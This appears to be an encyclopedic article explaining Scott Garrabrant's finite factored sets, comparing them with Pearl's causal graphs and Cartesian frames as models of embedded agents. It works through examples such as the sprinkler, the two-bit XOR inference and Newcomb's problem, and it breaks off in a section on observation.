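# Finite factored sets and Pearl's causal graphs as models of embedded agents

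## Causal graphs, embedded agents and Cartesian frames, up to 2020

Finite factored sets are a mathematical framework that uses patterns of statistical independence to infer which variables come before others. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, introduced them in 2021. They are meant as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of cause and effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1980s onward. Garrabrant's motivation came from the theory of embedded agents. An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on, and so is its reasoning. Diagrams of such agents tend to contain loops, which causal graphs do not allow.

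### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows, which never form a loop, run from causes to effects. Garrabrant introduces the subject with an example of Pearl's. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, rain and sprinkler both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery:

season → rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement
season → sprinkler → wet pavement

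No arrow runs directly from season to pavement, because the season affects the pavement only through the rain and the sprinkler. To turn the picture into a probability model, one gives each variable a probability for every combination of values of its direct causes, and multiplies:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

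The multiplication has to start from variables without causes, which is one reason for the ban on loops.

D-separation is a rule for reading from a causal graph which variables are independent once others are known. To apply it, one checks every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. In a chain, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. For example, once we know that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't help us predict whether it is slippery. Knowing a common cause also blocks a path. Rain and sprinkler use are correlated over the year because both depend on the season, but within a single season neither helps predict the other. A path through a common effect is blocked unless the effect or one of its consequences is known. If all paths are blocked, the two variables are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

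Inferring a graph from data requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from a numerical coincidence. Suppose that in the wet season it rains on 60 percent of days and the sprinkler runs on 10 percent, that in the dry season the figures are swapped, and that within a season the two are independent. The pavement then stays dry with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in both seasons, so season and wet pavement are independent even though arrows lead from one to the other. Changing only the wet-season chance of rain to 61 percent would make them dependent. In the discussion during MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the talk in which Garrabrant presented the new framework, the researcher Andrew Critch described such exceptions as having measure zero, meaning that probabilities picked at random from a continuous range would almost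 never produce one. That is reassuring for weather but less so for agents, which deliberately do things like adjusting a sprinkler to make up exactly for missing rain.

A correlation between two variables does not show which way the causal arrow between them points. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a survey in which people who exercise less weigh more. Weight might affect exercise, or exercise might affect weight. Since P(exercise) × P(weight | exercise) equals P(weight) × P(exercise | weight), any table of survey results fits both directions equally well.

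A third variable can settle the matter. Suppose a timer runs the sprinkler on 40 days out of 100, and it rains on 30 days, independently of the sprinkler. Both happen on 12 days, rain alone on 18, the sprinkler alone on 28 and neither on 42, so the pavement is wet on 58 days. Over all 100 days, the chance of rain is 30 percent whether or not the sprinkler ran. Among the 58 wet days, it rained on 30 percent of the days when the sprinkler ran (12 of 40) and on all 18 of the days when it did not. Rain and the sprinkler are therefore independent, but become dependent once their common effect, the wet pavement, is known.

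Given faithfulness and no unrecorded common causes, the only graph on these three variables with that pattern is rain → wet pavement ← sprinkler. The other graphs with the pavement in the middle (rain → wet → sprinkler, the same chain reversed, or arrows from wet to both) imply the opposite pattern, in which rain and the sprinkler are correlated but become independent once the state of the pavement is known. Someone with only a list of daily records could therefore conclude that the wet pavement is the effect, without knowing the order of events or running an experiment. The three rejected graphs imply the same independences as each other, so observing these variables alone could not distinguish them.

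### What Garrabrant's criticism covers

Pearl discusses this kind of inference in *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (2013), the online edition of chapter 2 of his book *Causality*, which first appeared in 2000. Garrabrant specifically criticizes this kind of inference, though in the MIRI talk he called Pearl's approach "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein". When Ramana Kumar objected from the audience that Pearl also relies on data from interventions, Garrabrant answered that chapter 2 does not, and that Pearl builds the larger theory elsewhere.

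Pearl's larger theory covers what happens when somebody forces a variable to take a value, which cuts the arrows leading into it, and what would have happened had things gone differently. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie arrange these kinds of question as a "ladder of causation" with observation on the bottom rung. Garrabrant's complaint concerns the bottom rung. In a footnote to *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) limits it further, saying that the tools are missing only when one has no interventional data.

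The first half of the complaint is that somebody has to supply the list of variables, and that list already contains a good deal of knowledge. Garrabrant mentions a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons correctly about the wrong variables. Including every variable that the possible outcomes allow would avoid the need for a list, but the number of variables grows very quickly. Rain and sprinkler have four joint outcomes. Each way of sorting these outcomes into groups is a variable, such as "did it rain?" or "did exactly one of the two happen?", and there are 15 ways to sort them. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 joint outcomes, which can be grouped in an astronomical number of ways.

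The second half of the complaint is that nearly all of these extra variables are deterministic, meaning that other variables in the model fix their values. The kind of inference described in chapter 2 handles such variables badly. Suppose the variables are the amount of rain in millimetres, whether it rained, and whether the pavement is wet. Any rain wets the pavement, and an unrecorded sprinkler may wet it too. All three variables are correlated. Once we know whether it rained, the amount tells us nothing more about the pavement, so faithfulness forbids an arrow between the amount and the pavement. Once we know the amount, we also know whether it rained, so faithfulness forbids an arrow between whether it rained and the pavement as well. This leaves the pavement connected to nothing, which contradicts the correlation. No causal graph on these variables is faithful to the data, simply because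 they describe the rain at two levels of detail.

In AXRP's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant acknowledged to Daniel Filan that parts of Pearl's work allow deterministic variables, but with much weaker inference, and was unsure whether determinism was the main disagreement. The deeper disagreement might be over what Garrabrant called "variable non-realism". On this view, if X and X′ carry the same information, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable responds to. A causal graph represents them as two nodes, so the question must have an answer.

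Most of this objection matters little to an epidemiologist, because the questionnaire fixes the variables and the model needs only one variable for rainfall. It matters for models that must represent the same thing at two levels of detail, and Garrabrant thinks models of agents are like that.

### Embedded agents and the loop

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain embedded agents with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clearly marked inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. These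 four traits make an agent embedded, and they overlap. For example, an agent made of ordinary parts may have copies of itself elsewhere if its world is large enough.

AIXI is a good formal theory of an agent like Alexei, but no such theory exists for Emmy. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is not computable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

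The difficulty appears even when an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability of taking the five is zero, and the expected result of taking the five, calculated by ordinary conditioning, is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. With enough time, it finds a proof that taking the ten yields nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true because the agent does not take the ten, which makes any statement of the form "if it takes the ten, then ..." true in logic.

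Causal graphs offer a partial remedy, because an intervention on the action node gives a definite result for both bills, including the one the agent will not take. Researchers still model agents this way; *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) places a Bayesian agent inside its universe and presents the arrangement as a graphical model. Causal graphs have trouble when a decision occurs in more than one place. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor, Omega, simulates a player and puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second one holding $1,000. Physically, the box is full or empty before the player chooses, but the player's reasoning has already run once inside Omega. MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), an essay by Garrabrant, argues that an agent in this position should not decide as though it could change nothing.

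Filan's example in the AXRP interview is homelier. A player of the board game Go thinks about what will follow from a move, makes the move, and then it does follow. If the player's model is an abstract version of what actually happens, then what happens determines the model. The model determines the move, and the move determines what happens:

outcome → player's model of the outcome → move → outcome

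That is a loop, and no causal graph can contain it.

One could reply that the player's model comes from the board and past games, not from the future, so the graph should have arrows from those to the model and none from the outcome. Filan raised a related doubt, that guesses can be wrong and so are not functions of reality. Garrabrant agreed but said a high-level description may still treat them as if they were. No law connects two pocket calculators doing the same sum, but a sensible account of them has one answer, not two that happen to match. Leaving out the arrow from the outcome seems good enough for an ordinary game of Go, but it is much less satisfactory for exact predictions. MIRI's essay gives the example of two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Each one's cooperation seems to bring about the other's, and no earlier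 event decides which comes first. In the interview, Garrabrant held that Newcomb's problem, a milder case, becomes truly circular only if the player can also partly simulate Omega.

Garrabrant suspected that such loops arise from treating a thing and a coarser copy of it as one variable. Causal graphs offer no good way to separate the two. The coarse version is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to coarse, and in the Go example this arrow closes the loop. If the arrow runs from coarse to detailed instead, one can always add a second coarse copy downstream of the detailed variable, as MIRI pointed out in its essay. The two coarse copies hold identical information, so they can be swapped.

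### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's first attempt at a better foundation, in October 2020, did not use graphs. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of an option and a state. It amounts to a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. In the simplest example the agent takes an umbrella or does not, and the weather is rain or sun:

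| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

An agent can *ensure* a set of worlds if at least one row lies entirely inside that set, meaning that some option guarantees the result whatever the environment does. Here the agent can ensure "I have an umbrella" (the top row), "I have no umbrella" (the bottom row), and anything weaker than either, such as "I have an umbrella or it is sunny". In total, it can ensure 7 of the 16 possible sets of the four worlds. It cannot ensure "I have an umbrella exactly when it rains", because each row contains one world that violates this. An agent *controls* a set if it can both ensure and prevent it. In this table, the agent controls only whether it has the umbrella.

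An agent that sees the weather first has two more rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny", so it can ensure the matching. Garrabrant uses this to define observation without mentioning sense organs. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one where the fact holds and the other where it does not. So if the environment has at least one state, an agent cannot observe what it controls. Otherwise it would have the impossible option of making a fact false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false.

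These definitions deal rather neatly with Emmy's lack of marked inputs and outputs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the opening post of Garrabrant's series, adds that one set of worlds admits many frames, so the line between agent and environment is a way of looking at the world, not a fact about it. But each frame still draws that line from the start. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a presentation for philosophers, says explicitly that the agent is formally separate from its environment. It introduces the table using Newcomb's problem, with one box or two in the rows and money or no money in the columns. All four cells are filled in. If Omega never errs, two of them can never occur, but the table cannot show this, so it leaves out the dependence between choice and prediction that makes the problem hard.

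Garrabrant was dissatisfied for a similar reason. A Cartesian frame is built on the assumption that the agent's option and the environment's state can vary separately. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant said that the function from option-state pairs to worlds should have been derived from something more basic.

Cartesian frames also handle time poorly. A frame does not represent the order of events, and it treats a whole course of action as a single option. *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of the series, recovers some notion of sequence using a game in which Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. In Yosef's frame, Zoe's digit is not observable, because his first choice cannot depend on it. If his first digit is treated as part of the environment, Zoe's digit becomes observable to the remaining agent, who chooses only the third.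 As an agent moves through such a sequence of frames, it controls less and observes more. This result is attractive, but the sequence of stages must be supplied in advance, and the post acknowledges that it only touches the surface of the subject. A year later, Garrabrant judged that Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. By then, the attempt to explain what allows two things to vary separately, without assuming it, had developed into finite factored sets.

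## Finite factored sets and the inference of time order, 2021

A Cartesian frame specifies from the start what can vary separately from what. With finite factored sets, the observer starts with a bare set of possibilities and must infer this structure from probabilities. The order of events follows from that structure.

### Factors, histories and order

A partition divides a set of possibilities into non-overlapping parts. It is equivalent to a question that has exactly one answer for each possibility. For example, the question "even or odd?" partitions the set {0, 1, 2, 3} into {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities with a set of questions, called factors, each with at least two answers, such that every combination of answers matches exactly one possibility.

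Garrabrant lists the four ways to factor {0, 1, 2, 3}. One uses the single question "which number is it?". The others each use two yes-or-no questions:

- small {0, 1} or large {2, 3}, with even or odd
- small or large, with outer {0, 3} or inner {1, 2}
- even or odd, with outer or inner

"Small" and "odd", for example, leave only the number 1. All three questions together do not work, because no number is small, even and inner. The numbers of answers to the questions must multiply to the size of the set, so a set of seven has only the single-question factorization, while a set of twelve has 13,638,241 factorizations. Garrabrant was surprised that the sequence of these counts was missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where combinatorialists look up such sequences, and added it in April 2021.

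The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. If the factors are small/large and even/odd, the history of small/large is just small/large, but the history of outer/inner contains both factors, because both are needed to tell whether a number is outer. X is before Y when X's history is contained in Y's, and strictly before when Y's history is also larger. X and Y are orthogonal when their histories have no factor in common. Here small/large is orthogonal to even/odd and strictly before outer/inner. This order depends on the choice of factors. If we choose small/large and outer/inner instead, both are strictly before even/odd.

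MIRI's talk compares a history to a past light cone in physics, which contains everything that could have influenced an event. An earlier event's light cone lies inside that of any later event it could affect. The talk's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their own state and the states of their eight neighbours. With the starting cells as factors, a cell's history contains nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. One cell is then strictly before another exactly when it comes earlier and is close enough for its whole history to fit inside the other's. This result relies on choosing the starting cells as factors. In the discussion below the talk, Garrabrant conceded that a large Game of Life computation has an "obnoxious number" of factorizations, all with different orders.

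### Conditioning and the fundamental theorem

Causal inference also needs a notion of independence given what we know, so histories have to take that knowledge into account. It is not enough to define a variable's history, given an event, as the smallest set of factors that settles the variable once we know the event has happened. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) use two coins to explain why in *Factored Space Models*, a later restatement of the framework.

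Suppose we learn that the two coins match. We can then infer either coin's value from the other. Yet under the obvious definition the coins could have separate histories, and so be orthogonal, because each coin determines its own value. The second coin now also determines the first, so the first coin has two equally small candidates for its history and no smallest one.

The definition therefore has a second condition, that the event must not tie factors in the history to factors outside it. If we take any two possibilities that fit the event, and combine the history's factors from one with the remaining factors from the other, the result must also fit the event. Combining heads-heads with tails-tails gives heads-tails, which does not match, so neither coin can be a history by itself. Given the match, each coin's history contains both coins, so the coins are not orthogonal. A third coin we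 have learned nothing about would be in neither history. X and Y are orthogonal given a variable Z if their histories have no factor in common given each value of Z.

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects all this with probability. Give each factor's answers probabilities and make the factors independent, so that the probability of a possibility is the product of the probabilities of its answers. X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution of this kind. In symbols, for all values x, y and z:

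P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

D-separation has a similar theorem for causal graphs. Garrabrant's proof represents events as polynomials. If the first coin has probabilities a and b of landing heads and tails, and the second has probabilities c and d, the polynomial for all four outcomes is ac + ad + bc + bd. This equals (a + b)(c + d), with one bracket for each coin. The polynomial for a match is ac + bd, which can't be factored this way. In general, an event's polynomial splits into one piece for each group of factors that the event ties together. The proof uses this to show that if a conditional independence holds whatever the probabilities are, the histories must be separate. Rohin Shah, who summarized the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, said he understood each step but had no great intuition for the whole proof.

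Because the theorem concerns every distribution and an observer has only one, inferring orthogonality from an observed independence requires assuming general position. This means that the probabilities are not special values, such as exactly one half, that create accidental independences. Faithfulness is the corresponding assumption for causal graphs.

### Inferring order from two bits

Garrabrant's main example has only two variables, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. Suppose that their joint probabilities are:

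| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| **X = 1** | 0.06 | 0.24 |

X and Y are correlated, which by itself fits an arrow in either direction. But the table also contains a third variable, V = X XOR Y, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they match. Adding up cells gives P(X=1) = 0.3, P(Y=1) = 0.38 and P(V=1) = 0.2. For variables with two values, one comparison per pair is enough to test independence:

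- X and V are both 1 with probability 0.06, which equals 0.3 × 0.2, so they are independent.
- X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.24, but 0.3 × 0.38 is 0.114.
- Y and V are both 1 with probability 0.14, but 0.38 × 0.2 is 0.076.

X and V are the only independent pair. To conclude something about time, we have to consider every factored set that could have produced the table, including those with hidden structure. A model therefore consists of a factored set and a rule that assigns an observable outcome to each of its possibilities, and several possibilities may share an outcome. In the forum discussion, Garrabrant gave the example of a coin that decides whether to roll a six-sided or a ten-sided die. There are 16 observable outcomes, but the model has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 possibilities, because each possibility also includes what the unrolled die would have shown.

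Now take any model that fits the table, and write H(X), H(Y) and H(V) for the three histories in it.

1. X and V are independent, so by general position they are orthogonal. H(X) and H(V) have no factor in common.
2. Y and V together settle X, because X = Y XOR V. Every factor in H(X) is therefore in H(Y) or H(V).
3. By step 1, none of them is in H(V). So all of H(X) lies inside H(Y), and X is before Y.
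4. X and Y together settle V, so the same reasoning puts all of H(V) inside H(Y).
5. V is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X).
6. H(Y) is therefore larger than H(X), and X is strictly before Y.

The simplest model has X and V as its two factors, with Y computed from them. The proof also shows that V is strictly before Y. A longer proof in the paper covers the case with a third bit, Z, that is related to X and V only through Y. It shows that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z.

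These proofs take some ingenuity, and in 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether a computer could always decide if an order follows from a given list of orthogonalities. There must be a limit on how large a model one has to check, but how to compute it was an open problem. The theory also had a gap for infinite sets. Whether an endless series of coin flips contains finitely many heads does not depend on any particular flip, so this variable has no smallest set of factors that settles it, and hence no history.

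Garrabrant used the same arithmetic to defend the word "time". The commenter cousin_it had objected that in a reversible system the final state contains as much information as the initial one, so it should serve equally well as a set of factors. Garrabrant replied with a system of two cells. The first never changes, and the second becomes the XOR of both at each step. If the cells start as X and V, they are independent at first but correlated one step later, when they hold X and Y. This distinguishes the starting state from the next one, although with two cells the system returns to its starting state at the second step and the cells are independent again.

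The proof can also be applied to concepts. Suppose each symbol on a page is a 0 or a 1, and is blue or green. Following a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, call a symbol "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Colour seems more basic than grueness, but logic alone cannot establish this, since colour can be defined from grueness and the digit as easily as grueness can be defined from colour and the digit. The probabilities can distinguish them. Let X be the digit, and let V be 1 for green, so that Y is 1 for grue. Then 20 percent of the 0s and 20 percent of the 1s are green, but about 37 percent of the grue symbols and only 10 percent of the bleen ones are green. The proof puts colour and digit before grueness. Garrabrant takes this to capture part of what makes a concept good, though the part is modest, because a printer that chose grueness and the digit independently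 would make grueness basic and colour derived.

### Fair coins and other coincidences

The inference fails if X and Y are each 1 with probability one half, because V is then independent of each, however strongly X and Y are correlated. Cousin_it's example was whether a person is above median height and whether they are above median age. Suppose 30 percent of people are above both medians, 30 percent are above neither, and 20 percent fall into each of the other two groups. The two answers then differ for 40 percent of tall people, and for the same share of short, old and young people. By the proof above, height would be strictly before age and age strictly before height.

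No factored set fits such a table. V would have to be orthogonal to both X and Y, so its history could not overlap with either of theirs. But X and Y together determine V, so V's history can contain only factors from their histories. V's history would therefore have to be empty, which would mean that V never varies.

Garrabrant replied that one should generally avoid probabilities of one half in this framework, just as work with causal graphs assumes general position. With two fair coins, whether they match is independent of each coin, but this independence is fragile. If one coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, as in an example that Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues discuss, the match is no longer independent of the other coin. Noticing the dependence would take on the order of 10,000 flips, however. Medians also produce exact halves by definition, and fair dice and random bits are common,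 so treating all of these as coincidences seems hard to justify.

As a remedy, Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to a factored set, though in 2021 this was only an idea for further research. One kind of symmetry would swap the answers to a factor, allowing for a coin that is fair by design, and the other would swap whole factors, allowing for repeated draws from the same source. Independence could then come from symmetry as well as from separate histories, so the fundamental theorem would no longer apply as it stands.

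A more awkward problem is that the inference usually does not apply to ordinary causation. A causal graph with one arrow, from X to Y, has three adjustable numbers: the probability that X is 1, the probability that Y differs from X when X is 0, and the probability that Y differs from X when X is 1. V is independent of X only if the last two are equal. In the table above both are 0.2 (0.14 out of 0.70, and 0.06 out of 0.30). If we raise the probability for X = 1 to 0.3, the joint probabilities become 0.56, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.21, and no two of X, Y and V are independent, so the proof cannot start even though X still causes Y.

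In the graph model, then, the equality that makes the inference possible is itself a coincidence. Cousin_it illustrated this with car ownership on Monday and Tuesday. The independence fails if people without a car are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs. Cousin_it asked how acceptable "conspiracies" among the probabilities differ from unacceptable ones. Garrabrant answered that the rule works in one direction only, and that general position is relative to a type of model. The two rates are equal automatically in a model with X and V as factors, but only by accident in the factored set for an ordinary arrow, whose three factors are X, what Y would be if X were 0, and what Y would be if X were 1.

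This seems right, but it means the inference is useful only where a single source of noise flips the bit regardless of its value. That would be true of a communication line that flips 0s and 1s equally often, but usually not of a medical test, because nothing makes its false positive and false negative rates equal.

### Earlier two-variable methods

In the talk, Garrabrant said that the framework could "infer things Pearl can't" and offered the two bits as proof. But researchers in causal inference had been determining causal direction from two variables for years, and one of their methods applies to this example.

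An additive noise model assumes that Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of the cause X. If such a model fits from X to Y but not from Y to X, the method identifies X as the cause. The first versions were for continuous quantities. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) extended the idea to variables with finitely many values by letting addition wrap around, as on a clock face. With only two values, addition is XOR, and the model becomes Y = X XOR V, where V is the noise. In the example, the noise from X to Y is 1 with probability 0.2 for either value of X. In the other direction, X differs from Y in about 10 percent of cases when Y is 0 and 37 percent when Y is 1, so no independent noise fits. Peters and colleagues showed that models rarely fit both ways. The exceptions they list include uniform noise and uniform causes,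 as in the fair-coin case. When the noise rates are 0.2 and 0.3 for the two values of X, neither direction fits and their method returns "I do not know".

Inazumi, Washio and colleagues (2012) went beyond two variables in *Discovering causal structures in binary exclusive-or skew acyclic models*. They assume that each binary variable is some function of earlier ones, XORed with independent noise that is 1 with probability other than one half. The last variable in the order can then be identified because, whatever values the others take, its probability of being 1 is either q or 1 − q, for some fixed q. In the example, Y meets this condition because it is 1 with probability 0.2 when X is 0 and 0.8 when X is 1. X does not, because it is 1 with probability 0.10 or 0.63, depending on Y. Their algorithm finds the last variable, removes it and repeats.

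*Factored Space Models* cites a different forerunner, Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens's *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015), which lists causal models of two binary variables with an equation to test each. For the model in which X is one hidden bit and Y is that bit XOR another, the equation is

P(X=0, Y=0) × P(X=1, Y=0) = P(X=1, Y=1) × P(X=0, Y=1)

Here both sides are 0.0336. Exchanging X and Y gives 0.0784 on one side and 0.0144 on the other, so the reverse model fails. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues point out that this method covers only two binary variables and offers no general model. They do not cite Inazumi and colleagues, whose method is not limited to two variables.

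Even the kind of inference in chapter 2 of *Causality* finds the answer if V is added as a third column. X and V are independent but become dependent once Y is known, as rain and a sprinkler do once we know the pavement is wet. This pattern gives X → Y ← V. The graph is faithful to all the independences among X, Y and V, although Shah presented the example as one where a variable is a deterministic function of two others, which causal graphs do generally struggle to handle.

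So "Pearl can't" is true only of that chapter's methods when applied to X and Y alone. Garrabrant's contribution is more general. It doesn't require assuming that noise is additive, and nobody has to think of V, because every partition of the outcomes is already a variable. Its conclusion also covers every factored set that could underlie the data, including those with hidden factors. Garrabrant acknowledges in the talk that Pearl's approach, because it takes the list of variables as given, can infer some things that factored sets cannot.

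### What "before" means

The other methods yield the conclusion that X causes Y, whereas Garrabrant proves only that X is before Y. Cousin_it doubted that the two conclusions were the same and gave three stories about envelopes with numbers inside. In the first, Alice looks into three envelopes and Bob looks into ten, including Alice's three. In the second, Alice looks into three and tells Bob what was in them, and he then opens seven more. In the third, Bob looks into ten and tells Alice what was in three of them. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's in every story, even the third, where she got it from him. Cousin_it suggested that "before" means something like "depends on fewer basic facts".

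The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that calling the relation causal was not quite right, but partly defended the label. To him, the contents of three envelopes do seem to come causally before the contents of all ten. If Alice might misread a number, what she perceives is no longer the same as what the envelopes contain, and the strict order disappears unless something else connects her perception with Bob's. If she could not misread one, nobody could change her perception without changing the envelopes. In his view, the third story sounds wrong because we imagine changing what Alice believes while leaving the envelopes alone, which the model does not allow. Garrabrant endorsed this view, at least tentatively, and thought it pointed to the largest disagreement with Pearl about time.

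Cousin_it was not satisfied and raised a case in which Alice reports three envelopes to Bob and keeps a fourth to herself. Her knowledge is not before his, because it depends on something that his does not. If she later forgets the fourth envelope, her knowledge becomes before his, as though forgetting had sent her back in time. Garrabrant accepted that this order can disagree with physical time, and gave such cases as part of the reason for speaking of time rather than causality. In Garrabrant's view, Alice's knowledge is just the information in it, so her knowledge after forgetting is a different variable.

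Cousin_it then asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y. "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," Garrabrant replied, and offered several partial ones. People who learn Y will tend to learn enough to work out X along the way. Anything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, so evidence useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. And if a causal graph without deterministic variables or accidental independences includes both X and Y, it will have a path of arrows from X to Y. This last answer would matter most to a scientist, but it does not apply to the two bits, because in any such graph X could be independent of X XOR Y only by accident.

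## What the framework offers embedded agents, and how researchers received it, from 2021

Garrabrant hoped to use finite factored sets mainly to model agents, rather than to infer order from data. In June 2021, in the ninth episode of the AXRP podcast, Garrabrant told Filan that such inference makes most sense for a trial one can repeat an enormous number of times, and that the work on agents would hardly involve probability. Researchers often model agents by drawing graphs of what influences what. Garrabrant hoped to draw factored sets instead and read the order from the histories. Fair coins, which defeat inference from data, cause no problem here, because orthogonality depends only on the factors. But the modeller has to supply the factors, much as a user of Pearl's methods has to supply the variables.

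### Variables as information

Factored sets build in Garrabrant's "variable non-realism", because two variables that carry the same information are the same partition. In the forum discussion of the talk, Garrabrant defended this view with the textbook example of smoking, tar and cancer. Someone might replace tar and cancer with "how much bad stuff is in the body?" and "what is the ratio of tar to cancer?". Garrabrant argued that no observation can settle which pair to use.

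A defender of Pearl could reasonably reply that even if a fire alarm's lamp and siren always go off together, it still makes sense to ask which one the night guard responds to, because a technician could disconnect the siren. A factored set can express this question only if its possibilities include a disconnected siren, in which case the lamp and siren are different partitions. Garrabrant's view therefore loses nothing as long as the set covers every intervention anyone might care about. Garrabrant accepted that structural equation models, the systems of equations behind Pearl's treatment of interventions, contain more structure than a factored set, but denied that this extra structure is real.

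### The proposed way out of the loop

Garrabrant's shortest definition of agency was *time travel*, because an agent chooses an action for its consequences, which come later. To remove the resulting loop, Garrabrant's 2021 paper treats the agent's model of the effects as a coarser version of the world after the decision. A coarser variable never needs more factors than a finer one, so the model can come before the decision, and the decision before the full effects.

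The paper gives no worked example, but a small one is easy to build. Take a game of Go with three factors: whether a group of the opponent's stones is weak, whether the player prefers to attack from the left or the right, and how the opponent replies. The player attacks from the preferred side if the group is weak and defends otherwise. An attack on a weak group always captures it. The histories are then:

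- the player's model ("the group will be captured"): weakness
- the decision: weakness and preferred side
- the final position: weakness, preferred side and replies

Each history contains the one above it, so the model is strictly before the decision, and the decision is strictly before the final position. The model is also a coarse version of the final position, which shows whether the group was captured, but this does not create a loop.

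However, the player never defends against a weak group in any possibility in this set, so we can't make the comparison that made attacking attractive. We could add a factor for whether the player follows the plan. Capture would then depend on that factor too, so a prediction of capture that is always right would have to include the player's choice before the player has made it. We could instead limit the prediction to the weakness of the group, but that is an ordinary fact about the board, and a causal graph can put it before the move without a loop.

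Mistaken models lead to a similar conclusion. Readers of *Saving Time* objected that an agent acts on its estimate of the future, not on the future itself. One gave the example of trading bots with a faulty formula, and another remarked that agents who could act on the actual future would never lose money on the stock market. A mistaken model is not a coarse version of the outcome, because it is not a function of the outcome. If we give the Go player a factor for misjudging the group, that factor enters the history of the model, then of the decision, then of the final position. The order is preserved because the judgement influences the move and the move influences the position, which a graph can show equally well.

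In Newcomb's problem with an Omega that never errs, Garrabrant treats the prediction and the choice as a single variable that affects both how the boxes are filled and which are taken. This avoids a loop, but neither the prediction nor the choice then comes strictly before the other. *Saving Time* had called for more, namely an abstract version of the action that comes before the boxes are filled.

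If Omega sometimes errs, the order of choice and prediction depends on the source of the errors. Suppose Omega gets 10 percent of players wrong, whatever they choose. If the factors are choice and error, the prediction depends on both, so the choice is strictly before the prediction, as Garrabrant would like. Suppose instead that Omega reads every player's intention correctly, but 10 percent of players change their minds at the last moment. The factors are then intention and change of mind. The prediction matches the intention, while the choice depends on both factors, so the prediction is strictly before the choice. Causal graphs can represent both cases.

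Garrabrant thought that coarse copies become necessary when the player can also partly simulate Omega. A complete prediction of the player's computation would not fit inside that computation, and a player who could read one might do the opposite of what it predicted. A coarser prediction does fit, such as a proof that the player will take one box, and the full computation is then a later and finer version of the same thing. Graphs handle this case worst, but Garrabrant did not construct a factored set for it.

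The framework also cannot yet infer the order of such logical facts. In MIRI's essay, Garrabrant rated finite factored sets about as technically interesting as logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The 2021 paper names a major obstacle to applying the new inference to those probabilities, which is that logical induction will probably often give four alternatives roughly equal probability, as two fair coin flips would.

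Garrabrant suggested to Filan that graphs could also be adapted, by adding an undirected line between a model and the thing it models to represent a logical connection that is not causal. A reader of *Saving Time* pointed out that Roland Poellinger had already proposed something similar for Newcomb's problem. Poellinger's line joins the player's choice to Omega's prediction, and the line remains when someone intervenes on the choice.

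### Observation

The last part of the 2021 paper, which Garrabrant labels as speculative, contains several definitions for agents. One of them concerns observation. An agent observes an event, relative to the things it cares about, if two conditions hold:

1. The agent's choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens.
2. Given that the event does not happen, the agent's choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about.

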